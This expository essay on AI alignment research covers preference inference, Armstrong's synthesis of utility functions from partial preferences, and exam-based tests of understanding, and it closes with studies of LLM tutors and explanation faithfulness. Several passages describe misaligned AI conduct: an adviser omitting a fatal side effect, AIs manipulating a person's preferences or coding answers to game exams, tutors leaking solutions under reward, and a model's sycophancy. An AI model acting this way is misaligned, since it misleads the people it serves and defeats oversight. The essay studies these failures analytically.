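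The practical successes of reward inference need careful interpretation for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the economists' and computer scientists' versions of the method. It finds that both can predict behaviour accurately in new situations when their assumptions are approximately right, but that those assumptions are hard to verify. In one example, a driving system's learned rewards guided it well in scenarios absent from its training. New situations can rule out some planners within a restricted family, but they can't show that the developer chose the right family, since all five explanations of the official's behaviour predict the same choices everywhere.

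Some recent work goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann and questions whether people have a reward function at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that a theory in which people complete patterns, with no numerical reward, can explain the same data as theories based on reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the possibility that some human values have no common scale. If a person has no reward function, an AI that is unsure which one they have would be unsure about the wrong thing, because its mathematics cannot represent that possibility.

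### The assumptions people share

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that people who have just lost their temper are not pursuing what they want most. Another might be that people generally do better than chance by their own standards, which would eliminate both fools in the table.

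An invented poker game shows how much an inferred preference depends on such assumptions. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has them. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Examining Alice's reasoning could show which one is hers if one part were clearly an estimate of the cards and another clearly an interpretation of Bob's behaviour. But for a human brain, someone would first have to establish what each part represents.

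For some purposes, it can be enough to make the modest assumption that a person's average losses shrink to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can then find the best option by the crude rule of assigning all the reward to whatever the person did last. This is almost the perfect chooser's reward function. After T choices, following the observer's guesses loses at most 1 more in total reward than the bound on the person's own losses, so the guesses become good on average if the person's choices do.

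*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours the richer assumption of resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Many apparent errors are then sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and doubted it. They thought it would be extremely difficult to work out which shortcuts were sensible in which surroundings, and that the approach would have to treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

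### What language models may have picked up

Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe what others want and where they went wrong, so the models may have picked up the shared assumptions without anyone writing them down. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out finding the assumptions in behaviour alone. A developer who trusts the judgements in the text has already made an assumption that behaviour doesn't supply.

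Some evidence suggests that models interpret people's behaviour much as people do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational behaviour than people showed. People make the same mistake about one another, and when both had to infer something from other people's decisions, the models' inferences correlated highly with the human ones. The models therefore seem to have learned a common human assumption that is partly false.

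*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a cruder error. Models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two made-up currencies. The larger number is enough to explain the choice, but in every response that the researchers reviewed, GPT-4o concluded that people preferred the currency itself. The models then favoured that currency too, almost as strongly as when people really preferred it.

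Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wide range of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers grew more human-like on tasks about preferences, but on tasks about beliefs the advanced large models often gave rational answers. This is close to the distinction a normative assumption has to make between tastes to respect and errors to correct. But the experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model could make that distinction in its own answers and still misread someone else's answers.

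A model that overestimates people's rationality would tend to infer from the official's choice that she wants A. It could avoid this mistake if it had information about what her briefing left out and assumed that she believed the briefing.

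## Preference as comparisons inside a person's mental models

If behaviour alone cannot define what people want, a definition has to use something else. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof, published a research agenda that uses people's thoughts. Someone who thinks "I wish I were rich" is comparing two versions of their life that differ mainly in wealth. Armstrong calls such a comparison a partial preference. He proposes to collect a huge number of them from one person and combine them into a utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the world and can serve as an AI's reward function.

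The Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) in which the AI does most of the inferring. People still have to supply the normative assumptions, and the main one is that the comparisons inside a person's mental models are that person's preferences.

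This assumption avoids the impossibility result because people who behave identically can think differently. An AI that could read their thoughts could distinguish the trusting chooser, who thinks the side effect is bad, from the trusting fool, who thinks it is good.

### Asking without steering

A person has only one or two such comparisons in mind at any moment. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives everyday examples, such as "this painting is better than that one" and "that was embarrassing". To find the rest, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, brief questions about imagined situations. For example, someone might ask the health official, "If two programmes worked equally well against cancer and only one had this side effect, which would you want?"

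The questions must be brief because a long conversation can create a preference instead of revealing one. Armstrong therefore discards answers that people give only in abnormal situations, such as under the influence of drugs. He still allows questions about strange worlds, as long as the person is in an ordinary state when answering.

Some short questions also prompt a long chain of reasoning. One example is whether ten firefighters should have gone into Notre-Dame during the fire to save a relic if there was a 10% chance that all of them would die. The answer combines several comparisons, about lives, risk and the relic, and Armstrong wants to treat such combinations separately from simple comparisons.

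Each comparison also needs a weight, which represents how strongly the person feels about it.

### From comparisons to numbers

Armstrong's first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides a description of the world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y+ and y−, and judges that

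(y+, z) is better than (y−, z) for every background z

When someone wonders whether to walk or run home, walking and running are in the foreground and Sweden's GDP is in the background. The background is irrelevant only while it stays within a reasonable range, and people's ideas of that range are often wrong. When the official compares A with B based on the short briefing, her background includes the assumption of no serious side effects, which is false for A.

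This definition can't express "the more people smile, the better", because it relates only two foreground values. *Toy model piece #1* therefore uses a preorder, a relation ≤ in which every world is at least as good as itself, and if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w. A preorder can contain circles. For example, someone might think that Australia's coastal cities get nicer as you go clockwise, which leads back to the first city. Armstrong collapses each circle to a single point, so all the cities in it get the same utility. Where the worlds form a simple chain, he spaces them evenly around zero, so that worlds with no, one and two smiling people get −2, 0 and 2.

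Preorders turned out to allow many structures that human thoughts probably don't have, and turning the complicated ones into utilities took a lot of machinery. In *Toy model piece #4*, Armstrong replaces them with a one-to-one map l, which takes a world x and changes one feature of it for the worse:

x is better than l(x)

For "more people is better", l removes one person. Applying l repeatedly produces a chain of worlds that ends when nobody is left. If a chain instead returns to its starting world, it is a cycle, and all its worlds have equal utility. In a non-cyclic chain of m worlds, each step down lowers the utility by 1 / (m − 1), so the top and bottom are always 1 apart.

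One reader asked how a one-to-one map could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, and suggested that this is really two partial preferences. Another reader pointed out that the maps are equivalent to preorders made up entirely of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed, but found the maps closer to what people seem to have in their minds.

The change also helps with a problem a reader found in the preorder version. Suppose one chain has four worlds and another has three, so their top worlds score 3 and 2. Now split the bottom world of the shorter chain into three near-copies that differ by the position of an atom, each very slightly worse than the last. That chain now has five worlds, so its top world scores 4 and overtakes the other chain's. Armstrong replied that such faint preferences belong in a separate partial preference with a tiny weight. In the later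 version, extra copies can't widen a chain's total range of scores, but they still shrink the gap between the original bottom world and the top one from 1 to 1/2. The result therefore still depends on someone separating the faint preferences from the strong ones.

### Combining the official's comparisons

Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function and add them up, but *Toy model piece #5* shows why this fails. Suppose that, among five outcomes, someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with weight 1. Each comparison adds 1/2 to the winner and subtracts 1/2 from the loser. The person prefers A to B, but both score 1 because B wins three comparisons and A wins only two.

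His replacement treats each comparison as a spring that tries to hold two outcomes a certain distance apart. For comparisons between two outcomes, the utility function U is the one that minimises

sum of w × (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

where w is the comparison's weight. The weight appears twice because it sets both the distance and the strength of the spring. In the example, A ends up 2/3 above B and 4/3 above C. This is a compromise between the 2 implied by going through B and the 1 implied by the direct comparison.

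The health official's answers might produce two comparisons:

| Better | Worse | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme A without the side effect | Programme B | 2 |
| Programme A without the side effect | Programme A with the side effect | 5 |

These don't conflict, so U can satisfy both exactly, and it correctly places B 3 above the real A even though she has never compared the two. Her approval of A based on the short briefing doesn't distort this result, because the method treats it as a comparison between B and an imaginary programme. If the adviser's reward is the utility of the programme she actually gets, the adviser now gains 3 by telling her about the side effect.

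Suppose someone then asks her to compare B directly with the real A. She finds the question confusing and prefers B with a weight of only 1. The three comparisons now conflict, and B's lead falls from 3 to about 2.2. Her hesitant answer therefore has some influence, but less than her clear ones.

The good result depends on somebody asking her about the side effect before the adviser tries to persuade her. If the adviser first convinces her to give the side effect a weight of only 1, A comes out ahead by 1. Armstrong relies on separate work to remove an AI's incentive to influence what it is learning.

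### Preferences about preferences

The full procedure first sorts the comparisons into those about the world, those about the kind of person one wants to be, and meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the method as combining them from the highest level down and updating the procedure after each level. Machine learning groups similar comparisons and extends them, so a fear of being mugged in one alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

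Most conflicts then end in compromise. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. For preferences about identity, he suggests using something close to the minimum of the values instead of their sum, so that a large gain in one part of a person's identity can't make up for the loss of another.

Meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives the example of a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the cube bin to the floor, and the floor to the egg bin, each with a weight of 12. The paper's formula puts the cube bin 10.46 above the floor and the egg bin 10.46 below it. The robot cares less about eggs than cubes, and this meta-preference lowers all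 three weights for eggs by 3, so the corresponding figure is 8.60.

Now suppose the robot has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This moves every weight by 1 towards equality. The formula then gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, so the meta-preference is too weak to make them equal. Armstrong doesn't want higher-level preferences to override lower-level ones automatically, since a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour shouldn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. *Toy model #6* similarly treats rationality as one way of resolving conflicts between lower-level preferences.

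Even one meta-preference could decide the official's choice. Suppose she thinks she is too squeamish about side effects and wants to care about them less. If this wish has a weight of 1, it lowers the 5 to 4, and B still leads by 2. If its weight is more than 3, A wins. An adviser trying to steer her toward A could therefore try to change her opinion of her feelings about the side effect, rather than the feelings themselves.

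The robot example also shows what happens when comparisons are missing. The robot dislikes objects moving along a conveyor belt, but none of its preferences compares an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. Because nothing links the two groups of situations, the method gives them the same average utility, so an egg at the start of the belt is worth +2, which Armstrong finds odd. When a reader asked why unlinked groups should have the same average, he replied in *Toy model piece #5* that there was no information to tell them apart. The official's method would treat an unfamiliar programme C the same way until she had compared it with something she knew.

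Armstrong has no settled way of handling meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself simple. He worries more that people tend to say no when a machine tells them what they really want. He suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also suggests that, if the utility function is known to be fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. The suggestion is surprising from someone who words the method's questions so carefully, because it would let an AI change the person to fit the definition.

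### An adequate answer for one person at a time

The finished function describes one person at one time, or over a short period. Armstrong leaves open how to combine different people's functions. He also makes no attempt to improve anyone's character. The method corrects factual mistakes, so if someone wants to date a person only because they expect it to make them happy, and they are wrong, the AI would steer them away. But a bigot's function would be bigoted. (Idealised reflection, which might change the bigot's mind, is a different proposal.)

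Armstrong accepts that many of the choices in the method are somewhat arbitrary. Looking for the most elegant function could be dangerous, because real preferences are untidy and an elegant formula might leave some out. He wants a function that is good enough, and he hopes that different reasonable choices would all produce one. Including all of a person's preferences helps protect against bad results. If some combination of preferences about pain and autonomy seemed to favour killing everyone, the person's strong preference against killing everyone would push the result away from that.

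Armstrong applies similar reasoning to approximations. Nobody could elicit millions of hypothetical comparisons, so a real AI would have to estimate the result. Suppose it considered ending all meaningful human contact because relationships can be painful. People can see that this would go against most of their preferences, so he argues that a very intelligent AI could see it too. A reader objected that if a separate procedure produces the utility function before the AI receives it, the AI's intelligence can't improve the procedure. Armstrong answered that the AI would be given the definition and acceptable ways of approximating it. This makes the AI's intelligence relevant, but it also means that the definition has to be right, which he said needed more research. In the agenda he put the chance that a safe AI could be built this way at over 10%, and the chance that some of the ideas would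 help other methods at 95%.

### What a thought is about

To use any of this, an AI has to know which physical states of a brain are about wealth or pain. This is an instance of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, the general question of how symbols get their meaning. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* explains that the problem is hard to avoid because people have an instinctive theory of mind but can't easily spell it out, so giving one to a machine will take deliberate effort.

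Armstrong proposes testing what a brain pattern means by what it predicts. If a pattern in someone's brain reliably carries information about how much money they have, it is a good candidate for their concept of wealth. But a brain has so many possible patterns that a researcher could construct a complicated one to match almost anything. The method therefore has to restrict which patterns count.

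More than one meaning can also pass the test. One pattern in the official's brain might predict both harm to patients and their complaints, because in her experience the two occur together. Armstrong thinks the differences between such meanings matter little within normal human experience. They could matter a great deal when an adviser can reduce complaints without reducing harm.

One reader added that the AI needs grounding too, because even a perfect account of what "wealth" means in someone's head is useless until the AI can connect it to its own model of the world. The reader wondered whether solving that problem would make it possible to just point the AI at "human values" and skip the partial preferences.

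### Extending concepts to new situations

A concept that is clear in ordinary life can become unclear outside it. Armstrong proposes following the concept's connotations, the other ideas that usually accompany it. For example, "natural" has no obvious meaning in a world of engineered organisms, but people who use the word often also mean healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to extend to such a world.

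The sorting robot faces a small version of this problem when a purple cube arrives. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly red and give a proportionally smaller reward, or put it in one of the room's spare bins, for objects that fall between the two kinds. All three rules give the same result for every red cube and blue egg, so the choice between them depends on how the machine-learning system generalises, on defaults set by the designers, or on the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron (a nearly round solid with 20 faces) is even harder to classify. This robot counts it as closer to a cube because it gives weight to sharp edges, but another robot might count it as an egg.

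When a situation is too strange for any of these rules, Armstrong favours caution. He gives unfamiliar situations less weight and suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous ones. In the toy example, objects that glow and change shape start to arrive, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot rewarded only for what goes in the bins can ignore the objects, so it has no reason to press the button, but one that is also penalised when objects leave on the belt might press it. For an object that counts as half cube and half egg, avoiding the risk is worth up to about 3.2, roughly a third of the reward for sorting a cube.

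But the robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that only the bins should matter. That weight is enough to remove its preferences about the belt, which eliminates both the absurd +2 for eggs and the robot's only reason for caution.

### Objections from readers

One reader doubted that machine learning could extend people's comparisons to all possible worlds, as the agenda had suggested. The reader values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system has them. Extending that preference seems to require solving a hard philosophical problem, so the reader would rather teach an AI how people do philosophy. Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to symbol grounding and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. His reply moves the problem to another part of the agenda but does not make it easier.

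Another reader questioned whether a utility function is the right kind of object. Suppose you want a robot that accepts correction, and you have a test that scores how the robot makes decisions. A utility function scores states of the world, so you have to convert the test into a utility function, and the conversion can introduce errors. A robot that is good at prediction might also find consequences of the conversion that you missed. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects human values to stop changing in the near future, and utility functions seem more stable than other kinds of goals when an agent can modify itself. He would rather choose a good stable point than let values drift to one. He doesn't claim that people already have utility functions. His argument is weaker for anyone who expects values to keep changing, or wants them to, and he admits that he has no full answer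 for people who see moral growth as part of who they are.

A third objection is that there may be no "actual" preference for the AI to get right. The reader argued that people are collections of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified model of them. Once the designers have chosen the model and the procedure, there is nothing to check the answer against. Armstrong largely agrees, which is one reason he writes of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. When he ranked the Star Wars films, he concluded that his ranking hadn't existed until he worked it out, and that he could have ended up with a different one.

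This makes it harder to say when the method has failed. Armstrong answers that people have concerns about the whole result that don't fit neatly into comparisons, such as the fear of a future that looks attractive but is secretly terrible. Designers can check a finished function against a few of these concerns, but they would then be relying on their own judgement, which the official might not share.

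### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises what it calls the preferentist approach more generally, arguing that preferences leave out much of the content of human values. Many values are "thick", meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. If the official calls a screening programme undignified, she is describing how it treats patients as well as objecting to it, and a weight of −5 leaves out the description.

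The paper also argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. Suppose the official can't say whether a programme that saves more lives is better than one that treats patients with more dignity. If the two were exactly equal, saving one extra life would make one programme better, but she may still be unable to choose even then. Assigning each programme a single number can't represent this. Armstrong's partial preferences can, since they leave many situations uncompared, but his synthesis then uses numbers to fill in the missing comparisons.

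The paper also denies that rational agents have to follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and points out that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. If that is right, Armstrong can't defend his utility function by appealing to rationality, though his argument from stability might still hold.

As an alternative, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A standard for health advisers might require them to disclose serious harms. The adviser would break this standard by leaving out the side effect, even if nobody knew that the official gives it −5. The official would still choose the programme.

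*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, published later in 2024, similarly argues that what is appropriate depends on the setting. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should therefore behave differently even with the same user.

Developers who train a system to follow such a standard still have to measure whether it does. An adviser could meet a simple disclosure rule by putting the side effect on page 300 of an appendix. A better rule would require the official to understand the harms that matter to her, but developers would then still have to define human understanding and human preference.

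## Understanding as passing a randomly chosen exam

Two years before his agenda on preferences, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to measure understanding. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, an AI explains something to a person and earns a reward if the person then answers a question about it correctly. The question is drawn at random from a very large set, and the AI doesn't know it in advance.

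Armstrong wanted such a measure because an AI can tell people the truth without helping them understand. A true statement can mislead, like the promise to reduce cancer that doesn't mention that everyone would die. It can also be incomprehensible, like his invented claim linking ratios of obscure proteins to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. Some answers are both misleading and incomprehensible. For example, if developers have a formal definition of "has cancer" but none of "is alive", they may learn that a plan would cure cancer but be unable to work out whether anyone would survive it.

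People's biases are a further problem. If the health official always halves the risks she hears about, an exaggerated figure would give her a more accurate impression than the true one. Armstrong asks whether an AI should allow for such biases, and how anyone could measure the accuracy of an impression. The reward in his proposal depends only on the person's answers, so an adviser would gain by exaggerating whenever that led her to answer correctly.

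He claims that passing exams is a necessary part of understanding, since a person who understands something better should be able to answer some new question about it. He doesn't claim that exams capture everything about understanding.

### Why the set has to be large

If the exam had ten possible questions, the AI could have the person memorise ten answers. A larger set makes this useless. Counting a question and its negation as one, suppose a person has memorised k answers out of N and guesses the rest. The expected score is

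k/N + ½ × (1 − k/N) = ½ + k/(2N)

Someone who has memorised 1,000 answers out of 1,000,000 can expect to score 50.05%, against 50% for guessing. They would have to memorise half a million answers to reach 75%. But a person who understands the subject well enough to work out 80% of the answers scores 80% however many questions there are.

Asking the person one question, chosen at random from a set of a million, is enough to make the AI prepare them for the whole set. Armstrong suggests using sets too large for even a machine to memorise, and he regards the weakness of human memory as a partial safeguard against memorised answers.

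### The teacher and the translator

Questions that a computer can define precisely are often as incomprehensible as the statement about proteins. Armstrong therefore adds a second AI to put these questions into plain language. His design works as follows, with the two AIs called the teacher and the translator.

1. Both AIs start with the same probabilities, P, about the subject. The set contains yes-or-no questions that are all close to 50-50 under P, along with the negation of each.
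2. The teacher receives new evidence and revises its probabilities to P′. It then talks with the person and tries to make them understand P′.
3. The person leaves the teacher, and chance selects a question. The translator explains the question in terms the person is likely to understand. It has P but not P′, and it never sees or hears the person.
4. The person answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

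Each restriction blocks a shortcut. A translator that had P′ could hint at the answer in its explanation. A translator that could talk with the person could piece together what the teacher had told them and then hint at the answer too. If 99% of the answers were "no", the teacher could skip the lesson and tell the person to always say no. Including every negation in the set prevents this, because always saying no then scores exactly 50%.

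The exam needs near-even odds as well as the negations. If P made "yes" 90% likely for some question, the translator could tell the person this, and the person would usually answer correctly without having learned anything from the teacher. Knowing the odds doesn't help the person guess when they are even.

An exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong holds it only occasionally, as a surprise. His earlier post *Humans as a truth channel* suggests an exam after about one conversation in a thousand. The rest of the time, people use what they have learned.

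If exams are the teacher's only source of reward and it can't tell when one is coming, their rarity doesn't affect which explanation is best for it. Rarity matters if the teacher has another source of reward. Suppose the official's adviser is also rewarded by the apparent worth of the programme she approves, so it gains 2 by leaving out the side effect. If the omission lowers her chance of a correct answer from 90% to 70%, and one conversation in a thousand ends in an exam, the adviser does better by disclosing the side effect only if the reward for a correct answer is more than 10,000.

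### The official's exam

Suppose the official's exam has a million questions, and a tenth of them depend on programme A's side effect. With a perfect briefing she scores 100%. If the adviser leaves out the side effect, she assumes there is none and gets all those questions wrong, so she scores 90%. If she had known she was missing something, she could have guessed, got half of them right and scored 95%. A false impression therefore loses her twice as many marks as a gap she knows about.

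A large set of questions makes memorising answers useless, but it also gives a single decisive fact almost no weight. If only 100 of the million questions depend on the side effect, leaving it out lowers the score by 0.01 of a percentage point. An adviser with limited time would do better to explain any topic that covers 101 questions.

One reader of the proposal raised a similar concern. Most of the differences between P and P′ could be insignificant to people, so someone could do well on the exam without grasping the differences that matter most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem and said he was thinking about it. (A different definition asks only about facts that would change the person's verdict.)

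Suitable questions may also be hard to find. Another reader of *True understanding comes from passing exams* struggled to think of questions that a machine could generate in bulk and that people could understand only with a translator's help. The examples that came to mind were questions like whether the 2,356th parameter of some system will exceed 21.783 at a certain time, given a huge table of starting values, and no rewording would turn that into a question about something a person could grasp.

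One reader suggested having a third AI write the questions and rewarding it for ones that are near 50-50 under P, that the teacher can answer from P′, and that the person gets wrong. The reader admitted that this isn't quite right, because the questions should be hard but not impossible.

Someone must also decide which answers are correct. In a comment on *Humans as a truth channel*, Armstrong allows the AI teacher's own estimate to serve as the answer key. The exam then measures how well the person has absorbed the AI's beliefs, and a mistaken AI can earn the full reward for teaching its mistakes. The official might not have an independent answer key until years after she had chosen a programme.

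### Correct answers without understanding

A person could also pass by memorising a code. The teacher might have the official build a memory palace by imagining coloured objects placed around a familiar building. A reader suggested that the translator could extract this information from her, but Armstrong pointed out that the translator learns nothing about her, so it would have to tell her how to use her memories without knowing what they were.

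The reader replied that this was possible. The translator could turn the question about proteins into something like "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?"

Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because the code can store facts instead of answers. Suppose each of the million questions depends on one of twenty facts in the new evidence. The official memorises twenty colours, and the translator works out which fact each question depends on, which is the reasoning the exam was supposed to test. The official then answers every question correctly while knowing nothing about either programme.

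Armstrong accepted that the trick could work if a person was able and willing to do better with a memory palace than by understanding. He thought it was brittle, since both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects, and suggested breaking it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He thought it very uncertain whether memorised data would beat something like genuine understanding when the set contained over a billion questions. The official might refuse to cooperate, since in 999 conversations out of 1,000 she would have to make a decision after hearing only a list of colours. But a subtler code, mixed in with a real explanation, would be harder for her to notice.

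Another reader thought that even a single AI could compress the answers for human use, as a computer compresses a file, and asked what this had to do with understanding. The reply was that the compressed answers have to run on a human mind, and understanding helps people run them.

The proposal also assumes that some other safeguard stops the AI from modifying the person's mind. *True understanding comes from passing exams* doesn't state this assumption, though one reader guessed it. *Humans as a truth channel* does state it, and Armstrong (2017), in *Hacking humans*, explains what it means. An AI might "hack" someone by getting them to take a specific action, by changing their values, or by overwhelming their independence so completely that they become a weak extension of the AI. Armstrong believes that, with other reasonable precautions, the design resists the first two but not the third.

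Getting the official to say "yes" doesn't raise her exam score when the question isn't known in advance, and making her care less about side effects doesn't help her answer factual questions about them. But an official under the adviser's complete control could memorise any code it gave her and would never object, and her exam score would not show that she was being controlled.

Armstrong gives one sign that an AI has too much influence: under the conditions in which it talks to people, it could convince anyone of anything. A person's beliefs would then be unlikely to track the truth. Passing an exam can't rule this out, because an AI with that much power could also convince people of the correct answers. (Whether rewarding understanding is itself a form of manipulation is a separate dispute.)

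### Tutors that give away the answer

Researchers have since trained language models as tutors, using a student's success after the lesson as the reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this with maths problems and a simulated student, which was another language model. The tutor and student exchanged up to 16 messages about a problem. The student then attempted the same problem several times, and the tutor's reward was

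share of correct attempts − λ (if any judge rejected the dialogue)

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the solution. The number λ set the size of the penalty. The researchers trained the tutor on 10,000 problems and tested it on 500 others.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
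| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor helped the student most but taught worst. It stated solutions outright or broke them into fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. This is what we would expect from Armstrong's argument, because the tutor knew the exam question in advance. The penalty greatly reduced these leaks, but it was based on the style of the lesson. The exam itself still couldn't show whether a student had learned something or was repeating an answer.

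Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned elsewhere, and that nobody had validated their tutor with real students. A random question from a large set would be closer to such a test. But using a simulated student removes one of Armstrong's safeguards, the limits of human memory. Their simulated student had the whole dialogue in its context when it answered, so a tutor could give such a student thousands of answers that no person would remember.

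The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reports the same conflict more widely. Tutors tuned to give direct answers can score high on task success but low on teaching. The survey calls the need for a believable simulated student the field's most overlooked problem, because both training and evaluation depend on one.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the student more believable by training simulators on records of real learners. In chess, their simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for the language model GPT-5.4 when prompted to imitate the player. They then used a simulator based on many players to train a tutor. The tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move, and wrote guidance. The simulator read the guidance and chose a new move. The tutor's reward depended on how much better this move was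 according to Stockfish, a strong chess program.

Competitive players then rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor wrote it. Across 74 ratings by eight people, 90.5% of the new tutor's responses contained no misleading factual error, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The average score for how well the guidance taught rose from 2.99 to 3.31 out of 5.

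These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that anyone learned chess, because the people only read the guidance and didn't take the "exam" that the simulated students took. The new tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, so the improvement in accuracy may not be due to the simulated student.

The simulator may also have been too easy to teach. After reading guidance, it switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. But in the chess training records, a language model had written the guidance and a chess engine had supplied the "corrected" move, so the 91% shows that the simulator follows guidance, not whether the real player would have. If an explanation confuses real players but not the simulator, the tutor isn't rewarded for improving it.

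### Explanations that let people predict an AI

Another group of experiments tests whether people understand the AI itself. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this understanding as counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question x, a model's answer and the model's explanation, then tries to predict how the model would answer a different question x′. They may also conclude that they can't tell. A good explanation lets people make predictions about many kinds of question (generality) and get those predictions right (precision).

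This is close to Armstrong's exam, with the model's behaviour as the subject. General explanations correspond to understanding, and narrow ones are more like memorised answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news. The explanation "the summary should include the key event" helps predict the model's summaries of far more articles than "the summary should mention the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics" does.

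Asking people whether an explanation is convincing can't replace such a test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports earlier research in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the models. It also notes that readers may rely on their general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Armstrong's near-even questions address this problem, since general knowledge doesn't help much with a question that is 50-50 before the lesson.

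*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and later with it. For instance, the follow-up to "Do all birds fly?" might be "Do some birds fly?" The human part of the study used 50 items with seven follow-up questions each. Explanations made both people and models more accurate. A weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted the answers reasonably well without explanations.

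The gains varied a lot with how Hong and Roth constructed the follow-up questions. That supports the concern about question selection in Armstrong's proposal, because the same explanation can seem very useful or nearly useless depending on who writes the exam.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations contained useful predictive information for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the original explanations from the two models it tested did not help other models predict them. After training, their explanations helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the results may differ because the studies used different kinds of task. In both studies the readers were language models.

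### Rewarding an AI for being predictable

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used this kind of exam as a training signal. They wanted the reasoning that a model writes before its answer to show what influenced the answer. In one set of experiments, they added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. A second language model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. Training reinforced reasoning that led to correct predictions. When the reasoning failed, the first model rewrote it, often to mention the cue's influence, and was trained on versions that passed.

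The reader's accuracy improved by about 35 percentage points, on a measure that accounts for both missed influences and false alarms. In one example, training made the model's flattery of the user explicit in its reasoning but did not remove it. The user describes eating her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it was acceptable. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion but justified agreeing with her on moral grounds, without acknowledging that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, its reasoning concluded that the act was wrong, then openly changed the answer to match hers.

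The method barely helped when a cue argued against an option, and training on cues did not transfer to more general follow-up questions. When Hase and Potts trained on general questions directly, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. They had kept only questions on which the model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so that the reader would have to use the reasoning.

On two sets of general questions, the reader also became better at predicting the model from its original answer alone. The model's answers had become more consistent, but its reasoning was no more informative than before. When a reader of *Humans as a truth channel* worried that an AI could choose to explain something easy, Armstrong replied that neither AI chooses the questions. But an AI that explains its own behaviour can make the subject easier by changing that behaviour. If an adviser always recommended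 the cheaper programme, the official could pass any exam about its recommendations while getting bad advice.

### Solutions that people can check

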